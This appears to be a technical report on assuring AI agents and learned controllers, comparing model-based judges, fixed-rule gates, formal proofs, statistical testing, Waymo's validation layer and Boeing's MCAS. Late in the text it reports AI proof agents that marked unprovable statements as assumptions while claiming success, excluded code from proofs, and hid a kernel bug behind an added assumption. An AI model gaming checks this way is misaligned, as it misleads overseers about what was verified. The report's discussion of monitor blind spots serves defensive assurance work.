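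These results are strong evidence against asking a model to apply a rule that code could apply. For example, the airline shouldn't ask a model whether a customer booked within the last 24 hours. They provide little evidence about misleading emails, because Nguyen covers limits on medication, financial thresholds and required earlier steps, all of which code can check. Without the models' names, readers also can't tell whether current models would make as many of these errors.

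The comparison also used a weak form of model-based checking, in which models assessed their own work. *VReAct* (2026) instead requires a verdict that comes from a separate component, preferably a different model, and that the agent cannot ignore. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a model criticized plans and had them revised. The system found up to 90% of the faults and raised no false alarms. The survey notes that such a check still gives no guarantee, partly because a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it.

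*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) used a model to judge whether airline agents had broken procedure on tasks they appeared to have completed correctly. People reviewed all 131 cases the model flagged and agreed with 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. The false alarms came from different wordings that meant the same thing. This is good evidence that the model's flags were usually right, but it doesn't show how many violations the model missed.

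The airline could combine the two approaches. Code would look up the booking, work out whether the airline owed a refund, and pass that result and the draft email to a model. The model would only have to decide whether the email gave the customer the wrong impression, without calculating dates or relying on the agent's account of the booking.

### When the agent and the judge make the same mistake

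It is tempting to estimate the risk of such an arrangement by multiplying two error rates. Suppose the agent writes a misleading email 2% of the time, and a judge model misses 10% of the misleading emails in a standard test. Multiplying gives 0.2%, or 20 misleading emails in every 10,000. But the correct formula is

P(misleading email sent) = P(agent misleads) · P(judge misses it, given that the agent wrote it)

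The test measured how often the judge misses misleading emails in general, whereas the formula needs its miss rate on the ones this agent writes. Suppose half of these are careless slips, and the judge misses 10% of them. The other half come from a misunderstanding of the refund policy. The judge was trained on similar data and shares the misunderstanding, so it misses 90% of them. Its overall miss rate is then

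0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.50

and the airline sends 100 misleading emails in every 10,000, five times the original estimate. A judge from another developer might miss more of the slips, say 15%, but only 30% of the misunderstandings. It would miss 22.5% overall, and the airline would send 45 misleading emails. The judge that looked worse on ordinary slips would be the better choice.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or architecture. The tendency was also stronger among more accurate models. This weakens the argument that model checks will improve with each generation. The agent and the judge may both make fewer mistakes, but the judge may catch a smaller share of the agent's remaining mistakes.

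Anthropic's tester study shows the same effect between people and a model. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, but they caught only 6. The commands the classifier missed tended to look harmless to people too, so adding these reviewers would have reduced missed commands only from 116 to 110.

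*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and text like their own. It also points out that a judge's error rate depends on which version of the agent it is assessing, because each version writes differently. The airline therefore has to measure the judge's miss rate again whenever it updates its agent, even if the judge stays the same.

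Operators can reduce shared failures by using models from different developers, but similar training data may still give those models similar blind spots. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of investment agents, therefore recommends mixing in deterministic components. Operators can also give the judge different information, as Anthropic does by hiding the agent's explanations. To measure how often the agent and judge still fail together, operators can have people review a random sample of the agent's approved actions, including ones that nobody has complained about.

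### Letting a model restrict but not permit

An operator can use a model's judgment without relying on it for a guarantee. The arrangement is

allow = R and M

where R is the fixed rule's answer and M is the model's. If the rule rejects an action, the model can't reverse that. Anything the rule guarantees therefore still holds if the model is wrong, or even if an attacker controls its answers. With "or" in place of "and", a single mistake by the model would be enough to let a forbidden action through.

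This arrangement suits the part of the cancellation policy that code couldn't decide. When an insured customer claims to be ill, the fixed rule could require a medical document. A model could read the document and send doubtful ones to staff, but it couldn't waive the requirement because the customer's story was sympathetic. Adding the model's check also increases false blocks. If the rule wrongly rejects 1% of permissible actions and the model 0.4%, the two together may reject up to 1.4%.

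Whether a model check is a restriction depends on what would happen without it. Auto mode only takes permissions away for users who had let Claude Code run everything unchecked. But for users who had carefully reviewed each command, the classifier's approval replaces their own, so an action they would have refused may now run. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for these careful users, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

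Claude Code enforces some prohibitions through code and others through a classifier. Users' permission rules normally apply before an action reaches the classifier. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside service, which the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. A hard deny is less certain than a rule that code enforces, because the classifier first has to recognize that an action belongs in that category.

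*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar asymmetry to robots that keep learning. A robot may learn new skills freely within fixed limits, but widening those limits requires the operator's cryptographic signature. Qin and colleagues also tested whether teaching a model its limits would be enough. Three small models became more cautious in general without learning the specific rule. Two frontier models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, already made reasonable choices, and teaching them the rule changed nothing. The test had only 14 scenarios, and Qin and colleagues have built a system of the kind they recommend, but the results support their view that a model's learned judgment can inform authorization but shouldn't be the only basis for it.

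A restriction can cause harm when the system needs to act. If a model could veto commands to the water tank, it might stop the baseline controller from closing the valve, so its veto should cover only the agent's requests. In the care home, a model that recognizes an emergency can't let the robot into the room, but it can call a nurse, who can authorize entry. The home can also give residents an alarm button whose signal a fixed rule accepts as an override.

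These designs depend on people paying attention to approval requests. In the tester study, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Qin and colleagues similarly warn that signing becomes a ritual if requests are too frequent, and suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits the operator has already approved. Asking people to approve larger decisions may also help. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests, though they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

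## What it costs to verify the controller, the monitor and the model

Engineers can check a small controller on every input, but they can only test a language model agent on a sample. If a verified monitor guards the agent, they can combine exhaustive checks of the monitor with sampled tests of the agent.

| | Controller or gate | Agent alone | Agent with a verified monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evidence shows | The code meets its specification on every input | The agent fails less often than some limit, on inputs like those in the tests | The agent and the monitor rarely fail together |
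| Method | Proof, or a test of every combination | Tests on a random sample of inputs | Tests for the agent, proof for the monitor |
| Cost | Hours for a six-condition rule; about 20 person-years for the seL4 kernel | 3,000 trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000; 3 billion for 1 in a billion | The monitor's proof, plus far fewer trials than the agent would need alone |
| What ends its validity | A change to the code, the specification or the equipment | A change to the model, prompt, tools or customers | Any of these, though the monitor's proof survives a change to the agent |

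### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code follow a formal specification. People wrote the proof, and a program called a proof assistant checked every step. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort:

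| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools and libraries for the proof | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proofs about the kernel | 11 |

seL4 cost a total of $362 per line of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the proof at half a person-day per line. Other projects can reuse the tools, so Klein and colleagues estimate that a similar kernel and proof would take 8 person-years, or $127 per line. A standard cost model gives 4 person-years for a kernel of this size without a proof. According to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an earlier unverified kernel from a similar setting.

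Student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or make it insecure.

The proof did not cover timing. A separate analysis initially gave worst-case delays of about one second. After the developers changed the code, the analysis gave an upper limit of 481 microseconds for responding to an interrupt, while the longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds. Such differences don't matter for the tank's controller, which has minutes to act, but a controller that must act within milliseconds needs both kinds of evidence.

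A proof remains valid until somebody changes the code or its surroundings. The cost of updating it depends less on the size of the change than on how many other parts of the system the change affects:

| Change to seL4 | Time to make it | Time to update the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New command that combines existing ones | 1 day | About a week |
| Interrupts, memory pages and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

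Another change added a single-use permission for replying to messages, which broke assumptions that the proof relied on throughout the kernel. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again.

Verifying the airline's gate avoids most of this work because the gate is small and separate from everything else. If the airline adds a seventh yes-or-no condition, the number of combinations rises from 64 to 128, and a computer can test them all in less than a second. Deciding the right answer for the new cases takes most of the time.

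### Software under DO-178C

Manufacturers rarely publish what they spend on complying with DO-178C, so no figure for it is as well documented as seL4's. The closest public comparison comes from the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for its second-highest level, EAL6. (Their 2009 paper gave $10,000, which they later corrected as a typing error.) According to the seL4 project, the standard requires formal methods only from EAL6 upwards, and only down to the design. The seL4 proof therefore covers more than EAL6 requires, at about a third of the cost per line, although the $362 per line includes only the developers' work and not an official evaluation.

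For a small component, the paperwork is likely to take more work than the testing. The strictest coverage measure in DO-178C requires at least one more test than there are conditions, so seven tests could be enough for the six conditions in the airline's rule. Running all 64 combinations is easy and gives stronger evidence. At level A, the developers would also have to supply plans, traceability records and independent checks, which don't shrink in proportion to the code. An operator outside a regulated industry can run the 64 tests and have a second person review the rule without doing the rest of the level A work.

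### Finding out that the specification is wrong

A formal proof can reveal some mistakes in a specification. seL4's main specification took only 4 person-months to write, but the first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in it and another 200 in the detailed design. About half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. Mistakes that a proof reveals take fairly little effort to correct because the proof can't continue until somebody fixes them.

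Other mistakes don't make the proof fail. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. In one encryption program, a function packed two bits into each number, which was correct only for the smallest supported key size. The program still passed every proof, because Philipp's team had proved only that it would not crash or read outside its memory. It also passed the official tests for the smallest key size, but failed those for the larger sizes.

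In another program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for session keys. Every proof again succeeded, and two computers could apparently connect. But when the program communicated with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation written by other people, the first encrypted message failed. Comparison with something the agent had not produced revealed both mistakes. Replaying old conversations, as Yu, Kim and Choi did, provides the same kind of check for the airline's gate.

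A specification can also be wrong about the environment a program runs in. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine that writes new machine code while it runs, and a proof that the engine never crashes, whatever program a user gives it. The first version of the proof assumed that a processor always sees newly written code at once, but some processors can keep using an old copy until a program tells them to discard it. The engine made that request without checking whether it had succeeded. A second assumption, about where the operating system places data in memory, was also too optimistic.

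Ebner found both problems in minutes by asking an AI agent based on a different model to look for unrealistic assumptions. When Ebner corrected the assumptions, the proofs failed at the code that needed fixing. The proof for the tank's controller likewise assumes a particular pump, and checking which pump is installed costs far less than an overflow.

### How many tests the agent needs

Suppose the airline wants to show that its agent makes a forbidden cancellation in fewer than a fraction p of conversations. If the true rate were p, the chance of n independent conversations without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The airline wants this chance to be at most 5%, so that an agent as bad as p would rarely pass:

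(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. In the tests of Soteria by He and colleagues, an airline task cost about 3 cents with a small model and no safeguard. At that price, the tests would cost:

| Limit on the failure rate | Conversations without a failure | Cost at 3 cents each |
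|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $900 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $90,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $90 million |

The tests in the first two rows are practical to run, so testing alone may be enough for a privilege whose misuse does little harm. But the airline also has to judge every result. Ordinary code can check cancellations against the written policy, but the airline could then use the same code as a gate to block forbidden ones. Other results need human judgment, such as whether an email is misleading. At two minutes each, 30,000 results would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

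The agent may also fail during the test. If the airline plans for this in advance, it can allow one failure in about 47,000 conversations, or two in about 63,000, and still support a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000. If it instead corrects the model after a failure, it has to restart the count because the corrected model is a new one.

No realistic amount of testing can show that software is reliable enough for the most dangerous functions, as Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. They also considered running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. That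 calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing this at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an assessor starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will survive the next 1,000 hours is only about one half. Stronger confidence has to come from some other source, such as a proof or knowledge of how the program works.

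### Why a passed test may promise too much

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the situations the agent will meet in service. Many test sets don't meet this assumption. Suppose the airline writes 300 scenarios and has a model reword each one 100 times. If all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the 30,000 conversations contain only 300 independent trials and support a limit of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

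Pai's main example has the same problem. A neural network watches for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and it gets 12 images of each sign as the aircraft approaches. Its safety target allows about 2 failures in 10,000 flights, so the rule of three requires 15,000 independent flights. The developers can't count the 12 images as 12 independent trials, because glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next.

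The test result is even less reliable if some customers are hostile. Suppose the agent passes its tests and its true failure rate in ordinary conversations is below the limit of 1 in 10,000. If 1% of later customers use a trick that works half the time, the overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 200, 50 times the limit. Testers can include known tricks, but the result won't cover tricks that attackers invent later.

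Every model update also invalidates the old result, as explained in the section on change. An airline that accepts six updates a year has to run 180,000 conversations a year to maintain a limit of 1 in 10,000. Computing would cost about $5,400, but judging the conversations at two minutes each would occupy about three people full time.

Engineers can sometimes run fewer tests by choosing them well. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) considers a network that finds the runway in camera images, with an assumed limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches. The paper's method concentrates simulated tests on conditions where failure seems likely, then weights the results by how often those conditions occur. This works if a few numbers, such as distance and visibility, can describe each situation. The airline has no such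 numbers for its customers' messages and doesn't know how often each kind of message will occur.

### What formal tools can prove about a neural network

Some proofs about neural networks cover every input in a given range. In 2017 a tool called Reluplex proved properties of collision avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 neurons. One property was that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

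Formal verification tools can generally handle larger networks when the property to be proved covers less. The largest network in a 2022 international competition for these tools was an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tools had to prove only that very small changes to a particular image would not change its label. This property, called local robustness, does not establish whether the label was right or how the network would treat a different image. Durand and colleagues judged in 2023 that formal tools were still too slow and limited for realistic aviation networks.

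A language model is hard to verify because of its size and because the properties that matter are so broad. The airline would want to prove that no conversation can lead the agent to cancel a partly flown booking. That proof would have to cover every possible message from every customer, whereas a proof of local robustness covers only a tiny region around one input. For broader duties, such as never misleading a customer, nobody has a formula that the tool could check.

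Where proof is infeasible, a developer could try the argument-based approach of the Overarching Properties. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) apply it to a hypothetical level A system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the FAA. The system uses neural networks to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on the runway from camera images, and an autopilot then steers the aircraft to the centre line. The researchers conclude that the approach shows promise but needs further work to establish that it is robust and practical. Such an argument can organise the evidence and expose gaps, but somebody still has to produce the evidence.

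### Multiplying a failure rate by the chance of an imperfect monitor

A monitor can greatly reduce the number of tests the agent needs. As the section on model-based checks showed, an operator can't simply multiply the two components' failure rates, because both may fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a safer calculation in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*. For the simple component, they replace the failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has at least one fault that could ever make it fail. Then

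P(both fail) ≤ P(agent fails and monitor is imperfect) = P(agent fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

The first step holds because a perfect monitor never fails. It is cautious because it treats an imperfect monitor as failing whenever the agent does. The second step holds because whether the monitor has a fault doesn't depend on the input, even though a difficult input can make the agent and the monitor fail at once.

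Suppose the agent would overfill the tank on at most 1 filling in 1,000, and engineers put the chance of a fault in the monitor at 1 in 100. The chance of an overflow on any filling is then at most

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 fillings without a failure would support the agent's figure. Demonstrating 1 in 100,000 by testing the whole system would take 300,000.

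The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's failure rate in service is no higher than in the tests.
- The agent can't alter the monitor or get around it.
- The equipment works. If the valve also sticks on 1 closure in 100, independently of the agent, the limit doubles to 2 in 100,000.
- The engineers' doubts about the two components are unrelated.

The last assumption often fails because the same people may have supplied wrong information for both components. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for such shared flaws, which makes the limit approximately C + 10⁻⁵. If there is 1 chance in 10,000 that the agent and the monitor both rely on a sensor that reads far too low, the limit rises to 11 in 100,000. The shared flaw accounts for 10 of those 11, so the operator would gain more from a second sensor than from a better agent.

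Engineers have to judge the 1 in 100 themselves, because no test can measure it. They base it on how simple the monitor is, whether they have proved it correct or exhaustively tested it, and how carefully other people have reviewed its specification. Such a judgment is reasonable for a rule with a few conditions. But a language model that judges another model's actions almost certainly has some fault, so its probability of imperfection is close to 1, and the formula gives a failure rate close to the agent's own.

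The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the monitor never lets the tank overflow, and a 1% chance that it has a fault, in which case the tank may overflow on as many as 1 filling in 1,000 until somebody finds it. A company that installs the same monitor on 10,000 tanks doesn't spread this risk, because either all the copies have the fault or none do.

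The calculation covers only dangers that the monitor misses. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unnecessary interventions separately.

### Have AI-written proofs made verified code cheaper?

In 2026, AI agents began to do most of the work of verifying programs nearly as large as seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system kernel that was not designed for verification. Ebner's agents wrote both SafeJIT and its proof.

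| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days, two researchers with agents |
| SafeJIT (2026) | 6,476 | 485,000 | Four weeks, one researcher with agents |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent at most a little over half a person-year on the proof, even if they worked on nothing else for those 102 days. That doesn't include the cost of running the agents. Earlier projects had taken years of expert work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts CompCert, a verified compiler, at about 3 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof also uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

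The projects proved different things, so the table is only a rough comparison. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program, several processors running at once and power cuts. For certain commands, it also shows that the system can print only the correct output or an error, but not that it will print anything. SafeJIT's proof shows that the engine won't crash, but not that it calculates the right answers. The difference matters for an action privilege because a gate that never crashes may still approve the wrong cancellation.

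Philipp gives the most direct comparison of the time required. A junior developer had needed about six weeks to write one encryption program and prove that it would never crash. With AI agents, a similar program took about six hours of supervision. That is a fortyfold reduction, or about twentyfold counting the time spent preparing the agents' instructions. The comparison is based on one program and one developer, and the proof covered only the absence of crashes, a basic property whose proof had also missed the packing mistake.

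Other results suggest that the gains don't depend on one specialised system. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding agents do better than purpose-built proof systems. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes how one researcher with consumer AI subscriptions went from verified application code to a processor design in five weeks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a model small enough to run locally, which is useful for plants that can't send their code to an outside company. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, so people or stronger models would still have to prove the rest.

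The checking program protects the user from a false proof, but an agent can change what is being proved. One of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some statements, so it marked them as assumptions and reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof. An agent working on xv6 altered the kernel and added an assumption that hid a bug. Kaashoek and Zeldovich use an automatic check that lists every assumption behind their main theorem. An operator who buys a verified gate should ask for the same list and have somebody read it together with the theorem itself.

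### Is the specification now the main expense?

The seL4 figures suggest that specification could become a much larger share of the work if AI reduces proof effort. The proofs about the kernel took 11 person-years, or 132 person-months, and the main specification took 4 person-months, about 3% of the combined effort. If AI reduced the proof effort by Philipp's factor of 20 to 40 and left the specification effort unchanged, the proofs would take between 3.3 and 6.6 person-months, and the specification's share would rise to between 38% and 55%. That factor comes from one simple program, and the seL4 proofs are much harder, so the calculation shows only that a large increase is possible.

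The xv6 project gives more direct evidence. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that changing existing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. When they tried to prove what a user would see on the screen, their descriptions of the kernel's commands were too weak. They strengthened the descriptions step by step, and each attempt took about an hour. Agents wrote proofs well once they had a clear statement to prove, but were poor at choosing useful concepts. For the file system, for example, they described every change in terms of individual bytes until the researchers made them reason about files and directories. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each because the researchers hadn't fully understood what to ask for.

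Hickey also reserved human attention for statements, designs and rulings, and Philipp considers checking the specification against the official standard to be the supervisor's main duty. Soteria needed similar work on a smaller scale. People spent a few hours per benchmark checking the rules and still missed an error. The evidence shows that specification now takes up much of the human effort, but not whether specification or proof costs more money, because none of these projects reports the two costs separately.

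Cheaper proofs make little difference to the airline's six-condition rule, because an engineer could already test all 64 cases. They help more with the software around the rule, such as the database that must check and cancel a booking in one step, or the operating system that keeps the agent away from the credential. An operator can now consider verifying a component of several thousand lines that it could previously have afforded only to test. Verification will still require people who know the airline's policy or the plant's equipment well enough to notice when a precisely written rule is wrong.

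## Learned control and fixed logic in service

The effort needed to verify a component doesn't show how it will behave once it has authority over real equipment. Robotaxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles with a learned system choosing the path and other software checking it. Airliners provide evidence about fixed logic, including two short rules that met their specifications but still contributed to three fatal accidents.

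### How Waymo checks a learned driver

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the software chooses a path:

1. A network combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a description of nearby objects.
2. A second model, which interprets images and language together, looks for unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane itself is clear.
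3. A third network predicts what other road users will do and proposes trajectories, the paths the car could follow.
4. A separate validation layer on the car checks those trajectories.

The networks produce explicit lists of objects and road features as well as the internal numbers they pass to each other. Waymo says these lists make the check possible. If a single network turned camera images directly into steering commands, a checker would have no list of objects to compare the path with.

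In this report's terms, the learned driver holds the steering privilege subject to a gate, but the gate isn't a deterministic controller. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this validation layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. The layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

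Ordinary code could make some of these checks. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 30 m/s on a 50 m bend, that is 18 m/s², nearly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so code can reject the path without interpreting anything. Whether a gap in traffic is large enough to merge into depends on what other drivers will do, and a learned model is probably better at predicting that. Waymo doesn't explain in either post which checks are learned, so an outsider can't treat the layer as possibly perfect, which Littlewood and Rushby's calculation requires.

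The validation layer may also share weaknesses with the driver it checks. Waymo's main model generates both the trajectories and signals used to validate them. If the model failed to detect a cyclist and the layer relied on the model's list of objects, the layer would approve a path through the cyclist. Waymo describes the layer as independent but does not say whether it interprets the sensor readings itself.

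Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, defended the extra layer in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." Waymo has a commercial reason to argue this, since some of its competitors rely on a single network. But the argument also follows from the previous section, because nobody can verify a network of that size.

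Waymo trains its driving software offline. Software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and engineers train a new version on better alternatives and test it in simulation. Waymo releases the new version only if it finds no unreasonable risk under its own safety framework. Each release is therefore close to what the FAA calls a learned system, although Waymo, not a regulator, judges the safety evidence.

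### The paired systems in Mercedes cars

Nvidia supplies Mercedes-Benz with driving software that contains two complete systems, or stacks. According to Nvidia, a learned end-to-end stack does the core driving in the Mercedes CLA, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. In the CLA, the software assists a human driver. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes the same pairing in the larger S-Class, which Nvidia and Mercedes intend for future robotaxis, where no driver would be ready to take over.

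Running two stacks in parallel doesn't settle which one has authority. If the classical stack can veto the learned one, the classical stack's rules hold whatever path the learned stack proposes. If a selector instead picks the path with the better score, it could choose a smooth path that the classical stack would have rejected. Robohorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the CLA picks the safest and most comfortable path, and that this is usually the learned stack's. That sounds more like a selector, but a secondhand account from a minor outlet is weak evidence of how the software works. A buyer should ask what the car does when the learned path is more comfortable but the classical stack would reject it as unsafe.

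Robohorizon also reports that both stacks run on one chip. If so, a chip fault could stop the driving stack and its guardrail together. That matters less in the CLA, where a person can brake, than it would in a robotaxi.

### What 271 million miles establish

Waymo has published much more about its results than Nvidia and Mercedes have about theirs. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

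| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with injuries, while cars driving the same distance at the human crash rate would have had about 1,023. The comparison includes every injury crash in which a Waymo touched something, regardless of who was at fault or who was hurt, even if the Waymo had stopped in the road. It excludes crashes into Waymos parked in valid spaces.

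Waymo's figures come from crash reports that US regulators require. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for unreported injury crashes, which it estimates at 32% of all injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such adjustment, so the adjustment can't account for most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

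In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from recent model years. Newer vehicles therefore don't seem to explain Waymo's lower claim rate.

The benefit varies with the kind of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The benefit also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human drivers' crash rates differ. The human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's was between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city.

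The comparison has several limits:

- It covers only surface streets. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough on freeways for a separate result.
- It combines all software releases, so a recent release could be worse than the average.
- It can't support a conclusion about deaths alone, which are too rare at this mileage.
- It doesn't fully match conditions such as the time of day, and the cities have little snow.
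- It compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

Even with these limits, the difference is large enough to be strong evidence that the whole system prevents injuries on the streets where it operates. That system includes the sensors, detailed maps, learned networks, validation layer, and remote staff who give the car information when it signals for help. The figures don't measure how much each part contributes.

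Suppose the learned driver proposed a path that would injure somebody once every 100,000 miles, and the validation layer stopped 95% of those paths. The cars would then have one such crash every two million miles. A driver that proposed such a path only once every two million miles would produce the same record without a validation layer. Waymo could show which case applies by publishing how often the layer intervenes and how the driver performs in simulation without it.

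The record therefore doesn't support giving a learned component control without a check, but it does count against a rule that learned components should never hold a dangerous privilege. Nobody has a short specification for driving through a city, so the realistic alternative is usually a human driver, who crashes more often. By contrast, a program with six conditions can apply the airline's cancellation policy.

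### What the injury figures leave out

If several robotaxis drove into a construction closure on a freeway without crashing, Waymo's injury figures would not include the incidents, because they exclude freeways and count only crashes. A car can break a rule many times before anyone is hurt. Checking paths against traffic law might not prevent such incidents either. A rule against entering a closed road is easy to write, but it works only if the car recognises that cones or a line of patrol cars mean the road is closed.

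A regulator could respond by withdrawing only the privilege of driving on freeways without a person. If the car can reliably detect whether it is on a freeway, fixed logic can enforce that restriction however the learned driver behaves.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A fixed rule can also have too much authority. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the new engines made the nose more inclined to rise. Boeing added a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail. Its rule was roughly

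move nose down = high angle of attack and flaps up and autopilot off

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its final report (2019) that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor before the airline installed it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. In March 2019, another sensor gave a false reading on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

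The software did what its specification required. A proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded, and the code would have passed a test of all eight combinations of the three conditions. The false input came from a faulty sensor, an ordinary hazard that the specification didn't guard against. The function didn't compare that sensor's readings with those of the second sensor, which was working.

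Boeing had also increased the authority of MCAS during development. The US House transportation committee's report on the 737 MAX (2020) describes an early version that moved the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees and activated only if a second kind of sensor also measured a high g-force. Boeing later raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition so that MCAS would work at lower speeds. After that, one false reading was enough to cause a much larger movement.

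The 2.5-degree limit applied to each MCAS activation, not to the total. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. Two movements that the pilots didn't counter could bring the stabilizer close to its nose-down limit. An agent has the same kind of excess authority if its gate caps each payment but keeps no running total.

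Boeing's hazard assessment classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The Indonesian investigators found that this assumption had made reliance on one sensor appear acceptable. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that those tests did not reproduce a false sensor reading, which also sets off several other warnings. The pilots of the real flights had to work out what was wrong while dealing with those warnings.

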